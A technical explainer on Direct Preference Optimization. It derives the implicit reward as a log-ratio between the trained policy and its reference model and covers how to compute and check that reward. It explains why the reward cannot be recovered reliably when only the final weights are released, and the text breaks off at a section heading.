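# Recovering and reusing the reward model inside a DPO-trained language model when only the final model is released

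## What DPO learns and what a model release contains

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on comparisons between pairs of responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler way to get a result that developers had until then reached by reinforcement learning. DPO uses no separate model to score responses, but a score can be computed after training by dividing a response's probability under the trained model by its probability under the starting model and taking the logarithm. If training went well, the kinds of responses people preferred score high, and the score can serve as a reward model, which other training methods take extra work to build. Computing the score requires both models, and many developers publish only the trained one.

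### Preference pairs and the method that DPO replaced

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response y gives the probability of that response to a prompt x, written π(y|x). In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over responses.

Pretraining on a large body of text produces the *base model*, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2026) gives an example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush and then continues with text about executive orders, gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.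 Further training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The copy of the model's weights saved after SFT is called the *SFT checkpoint*.

Imitation requires good answers to copy, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. A *preference pair* records such a judgement as a prompt with two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. In the set-up that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the SFT checkpoint writes both responses and human labellers pick the better one. Many developers now have a strong model pick instead, or they take the chosen response from a strong model and the rejected one from a weaker model. The online edition of Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 as examples of the second method, with chosen responses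 from Qwen 3 32B and rejected ones from the far smaller Qwen 3 0.6B.

Turning such choices into numbers requires a model of how people choose. The usual one, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, supposes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y) and that only the difference between two rewards matters:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

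Here σ is the logistic function, σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ). Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change the probability, and DPO depends on that property.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that DPO replaced, uses the Bradley-Terry model in two steps. A developer first trains an *explicit reward model*, typically a copy of the SFT checkpoint with a new output layer that returns a single number instead of token probabilities. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the preference pairs. The standard check is *ranking accuracy*, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen response higher. Guessing gives 50%, and disagreement among annotators can put 100% out of reach. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language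 Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the RewardBench benchmark, puts the ceiling on some older human preference data at 60 to 70% for this reason.

The developer then optimises the policy against the reward model. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy to maximise

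E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The *reference model* π_ref is a frozen model, normally the SFT checkpoint. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the responses that the policy generates. It grows as the policy drifts away from the reference model, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalized. Without this penalty, the policy can drift toward responses that the reward model scores inaccurately, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counts four models in memory at once for this kind of RLHF, compared with two for DPO.

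### How the reward ends up in the policy

DPO starts from the same objective and solves it on paper. Both terms of the objective are averages over responses from the policy, so they combine into one:

maximise E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum:

minimise E[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β]

Since r/β equals log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm, into the denominator:

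minimise E[log(π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)))]

The denominator takes the reference model's probability for each response and scales it up or down according to the reward. These scaled values do not add up to one, so they do not yet form a probability distribution. Their sum over all possible responses is the partition function,

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

and dividing by it gives a proper distribution, π\*. The quantity to minimise then becomes KL(π ‖ π\*) − log Z(x), averaged over prompts. The policy has no influence on Z(x), and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore

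π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

This much was known before DPO, and it was hard to use, because Z(x) is a sum over every response that the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues read the equation in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The intractable term is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, the Bradley-Terry model looks only at the difference between their rewards, and β log Z(x) cancels. What remains contains nothing but probabilities from two language models. Putting the policy under training, π_θ, in the place of π\* yields the DPO loss for one pair:

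−log σ(β log(π_θ(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x)) − β log(π_θ(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x)))

The DPO loss has the same formula as the loss for an explicit reward model, except that β log(π_θ/π_ref), the *implicit reward*, replaces r.

The implicit reward also determines how much each pair contributes to training. The loss gradient weights each pair by σ(r(rejected) − r(chosen)), where r is the implicit reward, so a pair in the wrong order contributes much more than one the current policy already orders correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a loss that raised the probability of chosen responses and lowered that of rejected ones without this weighting. On summarisation, the model trained with that loss produced long strings of one repeated word.

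The ratio measures how much training changed a response's probability. Suppose the reference model gives response A a probability of 60% and response B 10%, and that after DPO the figures are 50% and 30%. With β at 0.1, the default in the original paper, A has an implicit reward of 0.1 × log(0.5/0.6), about −0.02, and B has 0.1 × log(0.3/0.1), about 0.11. B has the higher reward because training raised its probability, even though the policy still produces A more often.

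### In what sense the model is "secretly" a reward model

The DPO paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, is meant literally. This is easy to miss because DPO appears to train a policy directly, and Lambert calls the point often misunderstood. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that DPO removes the separate reward model but still models reward, through the log-ratio between policy and reference model. The code that Rafailov and colleagues printed in the DPO paper returns β times this log-ratio for every response, alongside the loss, in a variable named "rewards".

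Part of the claim is pure algebra. For any policy π, any reference model π_ref that gives every response a probability above zero, and any positive β, we can define the reward as r = β log(π/π_ref). Then π_ref exp(r/β) equals π, which sums to one, so Z(x) equals 1 and π is the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective for that reward. This holds whether a DPO run went well or badly, and even for two models that had no connection to DPO. On its own, it is therefore no evidence that the reward tracks anyone's preferences.

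Rafailov and colleagues also prove the converse, under the same two conditions. They treat two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, since such rewards predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy. Every class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one reward of the form β log(π/π_ref), so the implicit form can express any pattern of preferences that an explicit Bradley-Terry reward model can. However, the prompt-only term can't be recovered from the implicit reward. The implicit reward can therefore compare two responses to the same prompt, but comparing its scores across prompts doesn't show which response people would prefer.

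The implicit reward is the reward behind people's actual choices only if several further conditions hold. People's choices must follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the pairs must be numerous and varied enough to determine the reward. Training must also reach the true minimum over all possible distributions, not only over those that one network can represent. In practice these conditions hold approximately at best. The person computing the reward afterwards cannot control them, but does control one other condition, that the reference model in the formula is the one used in training.

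The DPO loss depends only on the gap between chosen and rejected responses. Lambert describes how DPO can lower the probability of both, with the rejected one falling further. A good response can therefore have a negative implicit reward, so only the order of the rewards and the gaps between them are meaningful.

Some evidence also suggests that the implicit reward generalises less well than an explicit one. Xiao and colleagues summarise several studies in which explicit reward models performed better with noisy labels and with prompts unlike those in training. Some RewardBench results fit this pattern. On the benchmark's ordinary chat pairs, Tülu 2 DPO 70B reached a ranking accuracy of 97.5%, level with the 96.9% of ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, the best explicit reward model on the benchmark at the time. On test sets from older preference datasets, the DPO model reached 52.8%, barely above chance,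 while ArmoRM reached 74.3%. The two models also differ in starting point and training data, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to DPO.

### The order of checkpoints

Which two models belong in the ratio depends on how the developer arranged the training. Lambert divides current post-training (everything after pretraining) into supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference fine-tuning, which includes DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model family from the Allen Institute for AI that follows this order, starting with a base model and then applying SFT, DPO and RLVR.

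The reference model is normally whatever came immediately before DPO. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) reports that two common training packages, LLaMA-Factory and TRL, freeze a copy of the policy at the start of DPO if the developer names no reference model. In that paper's experiments, the copy was an SFT checkpoint in some runs and the base model in runs that skipped SFT. The term "base model" is also ambiguous, because Lambert and colleagues and several later papers use it for the model from which DPO started, which may well be an SFT checkpoint rather than a pretrained model.

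Nor is the last checkpoint always the one that DPO produced. When reinforcement learning follows, the log-ratio between the final model and the SFT checkpoint splits into two parts:

log(π_final / π_SFT) = log(π_final / π_DPO) + log(π_DPO / π_SFT)

Only the second part, multiplied by β, is the DPO reward. The first part comes from the reinforcement learning done afterwards, and someone without the DPO checkpoint cannot separate the two.

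Releases differ in how much of this chain they include. The table draws on the checkpoint lists in *Represented but misread* (2026) and *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), two studies that compare models before and after post-training. For Qwen 3, it draws on Ettinger and colleagues.

| Release | Public checkpoints, in training order | Last checkpoint before DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | final model | not public |
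| Gemma 3 4B | base, final model | no intermediate checkpoint listed |
| Zephyr 7B β | base, SFT, DPO (final) | SFT |
| OLMo 2 7B | base, SFT, DPO, final model after RLVR | SFT |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | base, SFT, DPO, final model after RLVR | SFT |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | base, SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO, final alignment stage | reinforcement learning checkpoint |

Qwen 3 32B and Gemma 3 4B are included as examples of release patterns and are not known to have been trained with DPO. Some developers publish only the final weights. Others also publish the base model, which helps directly only if DPO started from it. A smaller group publishes every stage, which lets anyone compute the implicit reward as the derivation defines it. Even then, the order of the stages needs checking, because a DPO stage may not start where expected. In Apertus, it started from a checkpoint that had already been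 through reinforcement learning.

A model's name is an unreliable guide to which checkpoint it was trained from, and its documentation may omit this information. *Coopshift* (2026) reports from the model card that the 7B SFT checkpoint in the InternLM2 family descends from internlm2-base-7b, although the name internlm2-7b suggests that model as the parent. internlm2-7b had additional pretraining. Lambert and colleagues found that the pages for Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct and the Qwen chat models of the time mentioned DPO without making clear which reference model the developers had used.

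### A ratio with one term missing

The implicit reward compares a response's probability under the trained policy with its probability under the reference model, and the final weights provide only the policy. Someone with only those weights can calculate the response's probability under the policy, but not how much training changed it. The crudest workaround is to drop the reference model. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes this as setting π_ref to 1 for every response, so that the score depends only on the policy. Lambert and colleagues measured a clear loss of ranking accuracy when they scored DPO models this way. The alternative is to substitute another model for the reference model, which raises the question of how similar the two have to be.

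Several methods related to DPO don't use a reference model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists ORPO, which adds a preference penalty to supervised fine-tuning, and SimPO, whose reward is based on the average log-probability of the response under the policy. The probabilities used in SimPO's training reward can therefore be computed from the final weights, without an earlier checkpoint. If a release mentions "preference tuning" without naming the method, readers can't tell from that description whether training used a reference model.

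Recovering the reward is useful mainly because many DPO models are public. Lambert and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the public had access to more DPO models than reward models trained as classifiers, partly because DPO needs less computing power and partly because code and data for it were easy to find. Training an explicit reward model takes preference data, which many developers keep private, and a separate training run. Lambert describes RLHF as a whole as needing more computing power, data and time than instruction tuning. A DPO model's developer has already trained it on preference data. If the reward can be recovered, each such model could serve as a reward model for ranking candidate answers, filtering training data or training another policy.

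Recovering the reward model would also help people who don't want to train anything. Lambert and colleagues see reward models as the main place where RLHF encodes human preferences and values, and want researchers to be able to examine whose values those are. DPO produces no separate reward model that outsiders could request from the developer, so they have to use the checkpoints to work out what the preference stage rewarded.

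## Computing the reward when both models are available

If a developer has released both the DPO policy and its reference model, anyone can compute the implicit reward of a response, whether a person or a model wrote it. The calculation requires no training and no text generation. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write out the product of token probabilities that gives π(y|x). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

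log π(y|x) = Σ log π(y_k | x, y_<k)

Here y_k is the k-th token of the response, and y_<k is the sequence of tokens before it. Because the whole response is known, a model can compute every term of the sum in a single forward pass.

### The procedure

1. Confirm which checkpoint served as the reference model during DPO.
2. Put the prompt and response into the chat template from training and convert the result to tokens once, so that both models receive the same sequence.
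3. Mark which tokens belong to the response. The prompt tokens serve only as input.
4. Run the policy over the sequence and add up the log-probabilities of the response tokens. Do the same with the reference model.
5. Subtract the reference model's sum from the policy's sum.
6. Multiply the difference by β.

The two models don't have to be in memory together. A script can load the policy, save its log-probabilities, unload it and then load the reference model. For two 8-billion-parameter models at two bytes per parameter, this cuts the peak memory for weights from about 32 GB to about 16 GB. Saving the log-probability of each token, and not only the total, takes little extra space and makes errors much easier to find later.

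Step 1 usually means reading the model card and, if the developer published it, the training configuration. Some developers run DPO in several rounds. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), each round's policy becomes the reference model for the next, so the reward from the latest round compares the final policy with the policy from one round earlier. Using the original SFT checkpoint instead would add up the changes from every round. The reference model can also change within a single run. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, documentation for the TRL training library, describes an option that mixes the policy's current weights into the reference model at regular intervals. With that option on, no single checkpoint was the reference model throughout, so any choice gives only an approximation.

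Adding the log-probabilities in step 4 is correct for standard DPO, but some related methods average them over the response. Hugging Face notes that IPO, a variant with a different loss, does this. The choice can change the ranking. Suppose training raised the log-probability of a 10-token response by 4 and that of a 30-token response by 8. The longer response ranks higher if you use the sum, but the shorter one ranks higher if you use the average, which is 0.40 per token against 0.27.

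Counting the prompt tokens by accident does less damage. If the script sums log-probabilities, the mistake adds the same amount, log(π(x)/π_ref(x)), to the score of every response to that prompt, so their ranking stays the same. If the script averages them instead, the ranking can change.

### A worked example

Suppose two responses answer the same prompt, and the developer trained with β at 0.1.

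| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 30 tokens | 20 tokens |
| Log-probability under the policy | −42 | −30 |
| Log-probability under the reference model | −50 | −33 |
| Difference | 8 | 3 |
| Implicit reward | 0.8 | 0.3 |

A has the higher reward, by 0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that A is the preferred response is σ(0.5), or about 0.62.

Ranking the responses by the policy's probabilities alone would favor B instead, because the policy makes B about 163,000 (e¹²) times more likely than A. Part of this lead comes from B's shorter length, since each additional token lowers the total log-probability. But the reference model made B about 24 million times more likely than A. DPO multiplied A's probability by about 3,000 and B's by only about 20.

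### What the score can be compared with

The 0.62 figure is a prediction about the choices of whoever labelled the training data, and it depends on β. The same log-probabilities would give 0.51 with β at 0.01 and 0.92 with β at 0.5. A scores higher in every case, because multiplying both scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order. Someone who doesn't know β can therefore set it to 1 and still rank responses or measure ranking accuracy. Lambert and colleagues compare the log-ratios without β when they score DPO models on RewardBench.

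β becomes important again when another quantity enters the score. Chen and colleagues found that the responses with the highest implicit reward were on average 1,031 characters longer than those with the lowest, and they subtracted 0.023 per character to correct for this. If someone used the same penalty with a β ten times too small, length would count ten times as much relative to the log-ratio, and the ranking could change. The same problem arises when someone adds the implicit reward to the score of another reward model.

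The meaning of β also depends on the loss function. For TRL's alternative hinge loss, Hugging Face describes β as the reciprocal of the margin that training aims for. The log-ratio from a model trained with that loss can still rank responses, but there is less reason to treat σ of the difference as a probability of preference.

Implicit rewards can't reliably be compared across prompts, because they lack the term β log Z(x), which depends only on the prompt. Suppose response C, to some other prompt, has an implicit reward of 0.3. We can't conclude that people would rate C below A, because the missing term may be larger for C's prompt. Sampling more responses doesn't give us this term, because Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses, and r is the underlying reward we are trying to find. We can't substitute the implicit reward for r, since that makes Z(x) equal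 1 for every prompt.

This reward can be used to pick the best of sixteen answers to one question, since all sixteen share the same Z(x). Filtering a dataset by keeping every response that scores above 0.5 doesn't work, because the cut-off means something different for each prompt. Gaps between two responses to the same prompt are safer to compare across prompts, since the unknown term cancels. A gap of 0.5 on one prompt and 0.2 on another means that the policy and reference model together predict a clearer preference on the first.

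Explicit reward models trained on the same kind of pairs have a version of this problem. Their loss also depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't fix the overall level of the scores for each prompt. An explicit model may still learn a sensible level by generalising across prompts, but a user would have to test that.

### Scores for single tokens

Since both log-probabilities are sums over tokens, the reward splits into one term per token:

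r(x, y) = Σ β log(π(y_k | x, y_<k) / π_ref(y_k | x, y_<k))

For response A, the thirty terms add up to 0.8. Each term measures how much DPO raised or lowered the probability of one token at its position in the response. It would be useful if we could also tell from the terms which tokens made the response good or bad, which reinforcement learning calls credit assignment. We might not expect this to be possible, because the training data contain only judgements of whole responses.

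Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, a follow-up to the DPO paper, argue that the terms do support credit assignment. They treat writing a response as a series of decisions. The state s_t is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action a_t is the next token, and each token may earn a reward r(s_t, a_t). V\*(s) is the value of a state, meaning the total reward that the best policy can expect from that point on, after subtracting the penalty for departing from the reference model. Q\*(s, a) is the corresponding value of choosing token a, before counting that token's own cost under the policy. Two equations connect them:

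π\*(a_t|s_t) = exp((Q\*(s_t, a_t) − V\*(s_t)) / β)

Q\*(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + β log π_ref(a_t|s_t) + V\*(s_t+1)

Taking the logarithm of the first equation, multiplying by β and substituting the second gives

β log(π\*(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t)) = r(s_t, a_t) + V\*(s_t+1) − V\*(s_t)

The left side is the token's score, which equals the token's own reward plus the change it makes to the value of what can still follow. A token that commits the response to a factual error should therefore score low, even if labellers only judged finished responses. When we add the scores over the whole response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus V\*(s₀), the value of the bare prompt. V\*(s₀) cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt, just as β log Z(x) did.

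The evidence that real DPO models behave this way is suggestive but limited. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, on Reddit posts with pairs of summaries. In one post, a job applicant had asked for 38k to 45k and was offered 38k for an entry-level position. The researchers changed the offer to 250k and the position to management, then coloured each token by its score. The altered details stood out, while the scores of the other tokens changed little. The researchers judged this by eye on selected examples, gave no error rate, and call for a larger study.

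They also found that beam search with five beams raised the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's own by 10 to 15%. Beam search extends several of the most likely partial responses at once. The result fits their theory, but it is weak evidence about the token scores themselves, because the reference model drops out of the objective and the search uses only the policy's probabilities.

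Even if training reached the exact optimum, the token scores would not uniquely determine the labeller's per-token reward. Suppose Φ is any function of the state that is zero at the end of a response. Adding Φ(s_t+1) − Φ(s_t) to each token's reward changes the total by the same amount for every response to a given prompt, so the preferences and the best policy stay the same. A labeller who rewards a particular word and one who rewards only the finished answer can therefore lead to identical token scores. A low score means that the expected outcome got worse at that token, but not necessarily that anyone objected to the token itself.

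A trained model also only approximates the optimum, and DPO's loss constrains only the sum of the scores. Training can get the sums right on its preference pairs while distributing them badly among the tokens within each response. *TokenRatio* raises the related objection that methods dividing a whole-response objective among tokens leave the best choice at each intermediate point implicit. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* argues that using one network both to generate text and to model reward can make credit assignment inaccurate, and proposes a token-level reward model that separates the two tasks.

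The implicit reward also depends heavily on the specific tokens in a response, as Razin and colleagues found when they analysed how it changes during training. Raising the reward of one response may not change the reward of another with the same meaning but different words, or may even lower it. In the job example, a low score on "management" wouldn't guarantee a low score for "senior role". Anyone who wants to use token scores to locate mistakes, or as rewards in further training, should first test them on responses with errors in known places and in varied wording.

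### Errors that raise no warning

With most mistakes in this calculation, the code still runs and produces a believable number for every response. Some mistakes also leave the ranking partly intact, which makes them harder to notice.

A chat template is the fixed text and special markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Hugging Face explains that TRL applies the template automatically when the training data consist of conversations. DPO then adjusts the probabilities of text inside the template, so scoring text without it measures probabilities that DPO did not directly train. If the training data were plain text, adding a template when scoring would cause the same problem. The template may also include a default system prompt, so the system prompt used in scoring should match the one used in training.

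The effect of a wrong template will vary, but rankings can be sensitive to changes in the input. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) gave reward models four responses in different styles and three paraphrases of a prompt that called for one of those styles. The two DPO models ranked the four responses identically under all three paraphrases in only 56% and 59% of cases. The most consistent explicit reward model in the paper's main results did so in 60%, so explicit reward models share this weakness. A template error changes different parts of the input than a paraphrase does, but there is little reason to expect it to be harmless.

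Moving a space between the prompt and the response can also change how the tokenizer divides the text. *DPO Trainer* (TRL 1.5.1) gives an example with the prompt "The sky is" and the response " blue.", where the space belongs to the response. Putting the space at the end of the prompt instead could make the models score a token sequence that wasn't used in training.

Truncation can leave the end of a long response out of the computed reward. *dpo trainer*, another page of TRL documentation, gives a default limit of 1,024 tokens for prompt and response together, with the start of the sequence kept. With a 900-token prompt, only the first 124 tokens of the response are scored, so a script that inherits this limit will give identical scores to two responses that differ only after that point. A higher limit lets the script score later tokens, but if the developer trained with the shorter limit,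 training never directly compared those tokens, and their scores depend on how DPO generalised.

A complete response normally ends with an end-of-sequence token, which the model generates to stop. Its log-probability belongs in the sum if the training code counted it. Suppose DPO raised the probability of stopping after a given response from 5% to 50%. With β at 0.1, the end token contributes 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23, which is nearly half the gap between A and B in the worked example. Leaving the token out would omit this effect of training from the reward. Adding an end token to a response cut off by a length limit would be equally wrong, because the model did not generate one there. Some templates also have their own end-of-turn marker, so the script should count exactly the tokens that the training code counted.

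Numerical precision matters because the reward is a small difference between two large numbers. The 16-bit format bfloat16 can represent only every second whole number between 256 and 512, so a log-probability of about −500 stored in that format may be off by 1 before the difference is multiplied by β. The models can run in 16 bits, but the script should compute and add the log-probabilities in 32 bits.

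A mismatch in precision between the two models is more serious, because their rounding errors are less likely to cancel. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* shows how to load the reference model in 8-bit to save memory during training. Someone who later copies that setting but runs the policy in 16-bit compares two models that differ in rounding as well as in training. An average error of 0.01 per token would add up to 5 over 500 tokens, or 0.5 in reward at a β of 0.1. Because this error would grow with length, it could look like a preference for long or short answers. Using the same precision for both models is a good default. If the developer trained against an 8-bit reference model, the scores are worth computing with that version too, to check whether the rankings differ.

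### Adapters and the wrong reference model

Many smaller DPO models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of additional weights called an adapter. Switching the adapter off restores the frozen model, so a training library doesn't need to store a second model. *peft integration*, also from the TRL documentation, explains that the trainer uses the frozen base model as the reference when the developer trains an adapter and supplies no separate reference model.

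Switching off the adapter to get the reference model works if the frozen weights are the SFT checkpoint. It fails if SFT also produced an adapter that has not been merged into the weights. *Exploring DPO's Implicit Reward* (Shamima, 2026), a checkpoint release, documents this problem. Shamima trains an SFT adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B, merges it into the weights, and then trains a DPO adapter on the merged model. The correct reference model is the merged SFT checkpoint. Loading the base model with the SFT adapter and letting TRL switch the adapter off gives the raw base model instead, which changes every implicit reward without an error message.

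The resulting score contains an extra part:

log(π_DPO / π_base) = log(π_DPO / π_SFT) + log(π_SFT / π_base)

The last term increases the reward for any response that supervised fine-tuning made more likely, regardless of the preference data. In the worked example, suppose the base model gives A a log-probability of −70 and B one of −60. With the base model as the reference, A's reward is 2.8 and B's is 3.0, so B now ranks higher, although none of these numbers looks wrong on its own.

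Metadata can lead to the mistake. The release page lists Qwen2.5-0.5B as the base model, which is true of the whole family of checkpoints, but the DPO adapter belongs on the merged SFT checkpoint. Attaching it to the original Qwen weights would produce a policy the developer never trained, so the numerator would also be wrong.

Hugging Face describes a way to keep the SFT adapter separate, which is to load it twice under different names, once for training and once as a frozen reference. Loading two complete copies of the model also works but takes more memory. Merging the adapter is efficient but more complicated with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at very low precision. The developer has to restore those weights to higher precision, merge the adapter, and then either compress the result again or accept the higher memory use. Someone computing the reward later needs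 to know which of these versions served as the reference model.

The right reference is the model that DPO used as its reference in training, even if the developer chose it by mistake. If a run measured the policy against the raw base model, the base model belongs in the denominator. The default reference may also depend on the library version. *DPO Trainer* documents that TRL 1.5.1 defaults to a frozen copy of the model as it stood before DPO, but Shamima used TRL 0.15.2.

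### Checking the calculation

A quick test of the script is to load the reference model in both roles. Every reward should then be zero, apart from rounding error. Any other result suggests that the script handles the two passes differently, for example in precision, token masks or dropout. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training and should be off during scoring.

Another test uses fresh responses from each model, sampled at temperature 1 from the full vocabulary. The policy's responses should have a positive average reward, equal to β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), and the reference model's responses should have a negative one, equal to −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π). If the signs are reversed, the script has probably swapped the models. This test can't identify the right reference model, because any two different models would produce the same signs.

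Negative rewards for good responses are not evidence of an error in the script. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the average reward of the chosen responses should fall during DPO if SFT has already trained the reference model on them. When they skipped SFT in their summarisation experiment, the rewards of the chosen responses stayed above zero.

Comparing the script's output with training logs is a stricter test. TRL records the average implicit reward of chosen and rejected responses, the average gap between them, and how often the chosen response scores higher. If the developer published the final evaluation figures and the pairs used to compute them, the script should reproduce those figures closely. A clear mismatch can mean that the reference model, template or length limit is wrong, which a test using the same model in both roles would not detect.

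## What is lost when the reference model is missing or wrong

Without the right reference model, only the policy's own probabilities are left to rank responses. These probabilities are compatible with every possible ranking of the responses by reward, so they don't contain even a weaker version of it. Researchers who left out the reference model measured large losses in ranking accuracy.

### Why the policy alone fixes no ranking

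In the worked example, the policy gives response A a log-probability of −42 and response B −30. Suppose two developers publish models with these values. The first developer's reference model gave A −50 and B −33, so DPO raised A by 8 and B by 3. The second developer's reference model gave A −44 and B −36, so DPO raised A by 2 and B by 6. The first developer's implicit reward therefore ranks A higher, while the second's ranks B higher. If the two policies also agree on every other response, no one can tell from the published weights which reward is the right one.

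The same thing can happen with any policy π and any reward r, including a reward that reverses the order people prefer. Define a reference model by

π_ref(y|x) = π(y|x) exp(−r(x, y)/β) / C(x)

where C(x) is the sum of π(y|x) exp(−r(x, y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. This works whenever C(x) is finite, which is always true if the reward has upper and lower limits. The optimal policy for reward r is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). The two exponentials cancel, leaving π. The policy is therefore exactly what perfect training on r would produce from this reference model. Its implicit reward is r + β log C(x), which ranks the responses to a prompt in the same order as r.

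For example, to give A a reward of 0 and B a reward of 1 with β at 0.1, we leave A's log-probability unchanged and subtract 10 from B's. The reference model's log-probabilities must then be −42 for A and −40 for B, plus the same constant for both.

A reward and a reference model together have only one optimal policy, as *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) proves. But a policy determines a reward only if we know the reference model.

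This problem is well known in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour. Methods in that field usually assume that the expert maximises reward plus a regularising term, such as a bonus for randomness. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the same expert behaviour leads to a different recovered reward under a different regulariser. In DPO the regulariser is the KL penalty, which includes the reference model.

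*Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (2026) explains that, even with both models, the baseline of the rewards for each prompt is a matter of convention. This baseline cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt, but the comparison still depends on how the reference model's log-probabilities for the two responses differ, which is unknown when that model is missing.

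Real reference models are competent language models, usually from the same family as the policy, which rules out most of the strange reference models that the construction allows. A substitute reference may therefore work, but it adds information from outside the final weights, and that information has to be precise. The two developers' reference models differ in log-probability by only 0.2 per token on A and 0.15 per token on B, or about 20% per token in probability, and this is enough to reverse the ranking.

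### What the policy's probability measures instead

Splitting the policy's log-probability into two parts shows what goes wrong when someone uses it as the score:

β log π(y|x) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log π_ref(y|x)

A response's log-probability under the final model, multiplied by DPO's β, is the sum of its implicit reward and a term for how likely the response already was before DPO. Suppose these two parts are 0.8 and −5.0 for response A, and 0.3 and −3.3 for response B. A's reward is higher by 0.5, but B's second part is higher by 1.7, so B's total is higher by 1.2. If we treated the totals as rewards, the Bradley-Terry model would predict that people choose B 77% of the time. With the implicit rewards alone, it predicts that they choose A 62% of the time.

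The second part mostly measures how expected the text is. Common phrasing and familiar content raise it, while rare names and unusual wording lower it, even in an excellent answer. Each additional token also lowers it. People often call this fluency, although it also includes much of what the model learned in training. For example, a correct line of code can be more probable than a buggy one because the model was trained on a lot of working code.

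How much preference training would it take for the reward to outweigh this second part? Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, derive the answer for perfect training. If a share α of raters prefers response w to response l, the optimal policy satisfies

π\*(w|x) / π\*(l|x) = (π_ref(w|x) / π_ref(l|x)) · (α / (1 − α))^(1/β)

In the example, the reference model makes B e¹⁷ times more likely than A. With β at 0.1, the policy would favor A only if more than about 85% of raters preferred it. That threshold falls to about 54% with β at 0.01 and rises to more than 99.9% with β at 0.5. With a small β, the policy's own probabilities are therefore more likely to reflect the preferences, at least if training reaches the optimum.

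Real training tends to stop well short of the optimum. Chen, Malladi and colleagues ranked the pairs in the AlpacaFarm validation set by the policy's probability alone. Zephyr 7B DPO and Tülu 2 DPO 7B each put the preferred response first in only 42% of pairs. (They call this figure "ranking accuracy" and distinguish it from the accuracy of the implicit reward.) Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens raised the figures to 54% and 53%. They calculated that training to the optimum would have given these two models between 86% and 100%, depending on β and on whether they corrected for length.

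They trace much of this gap to the reference model. The models that developers use as references often rank preference pairs badly, and DPO rarely reverses their order. The loss can fall without a reversal. If A is the chosen response in the worked example, the DPO loss for the pair is 0.47, well below the 0.69 at which every pair starts, yet the policy still assigns B a much higher probability. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), which proposes an alternative to DPO, reports a similar result on training data. After DPO, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs.

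### Correcting for length does not restore the reference

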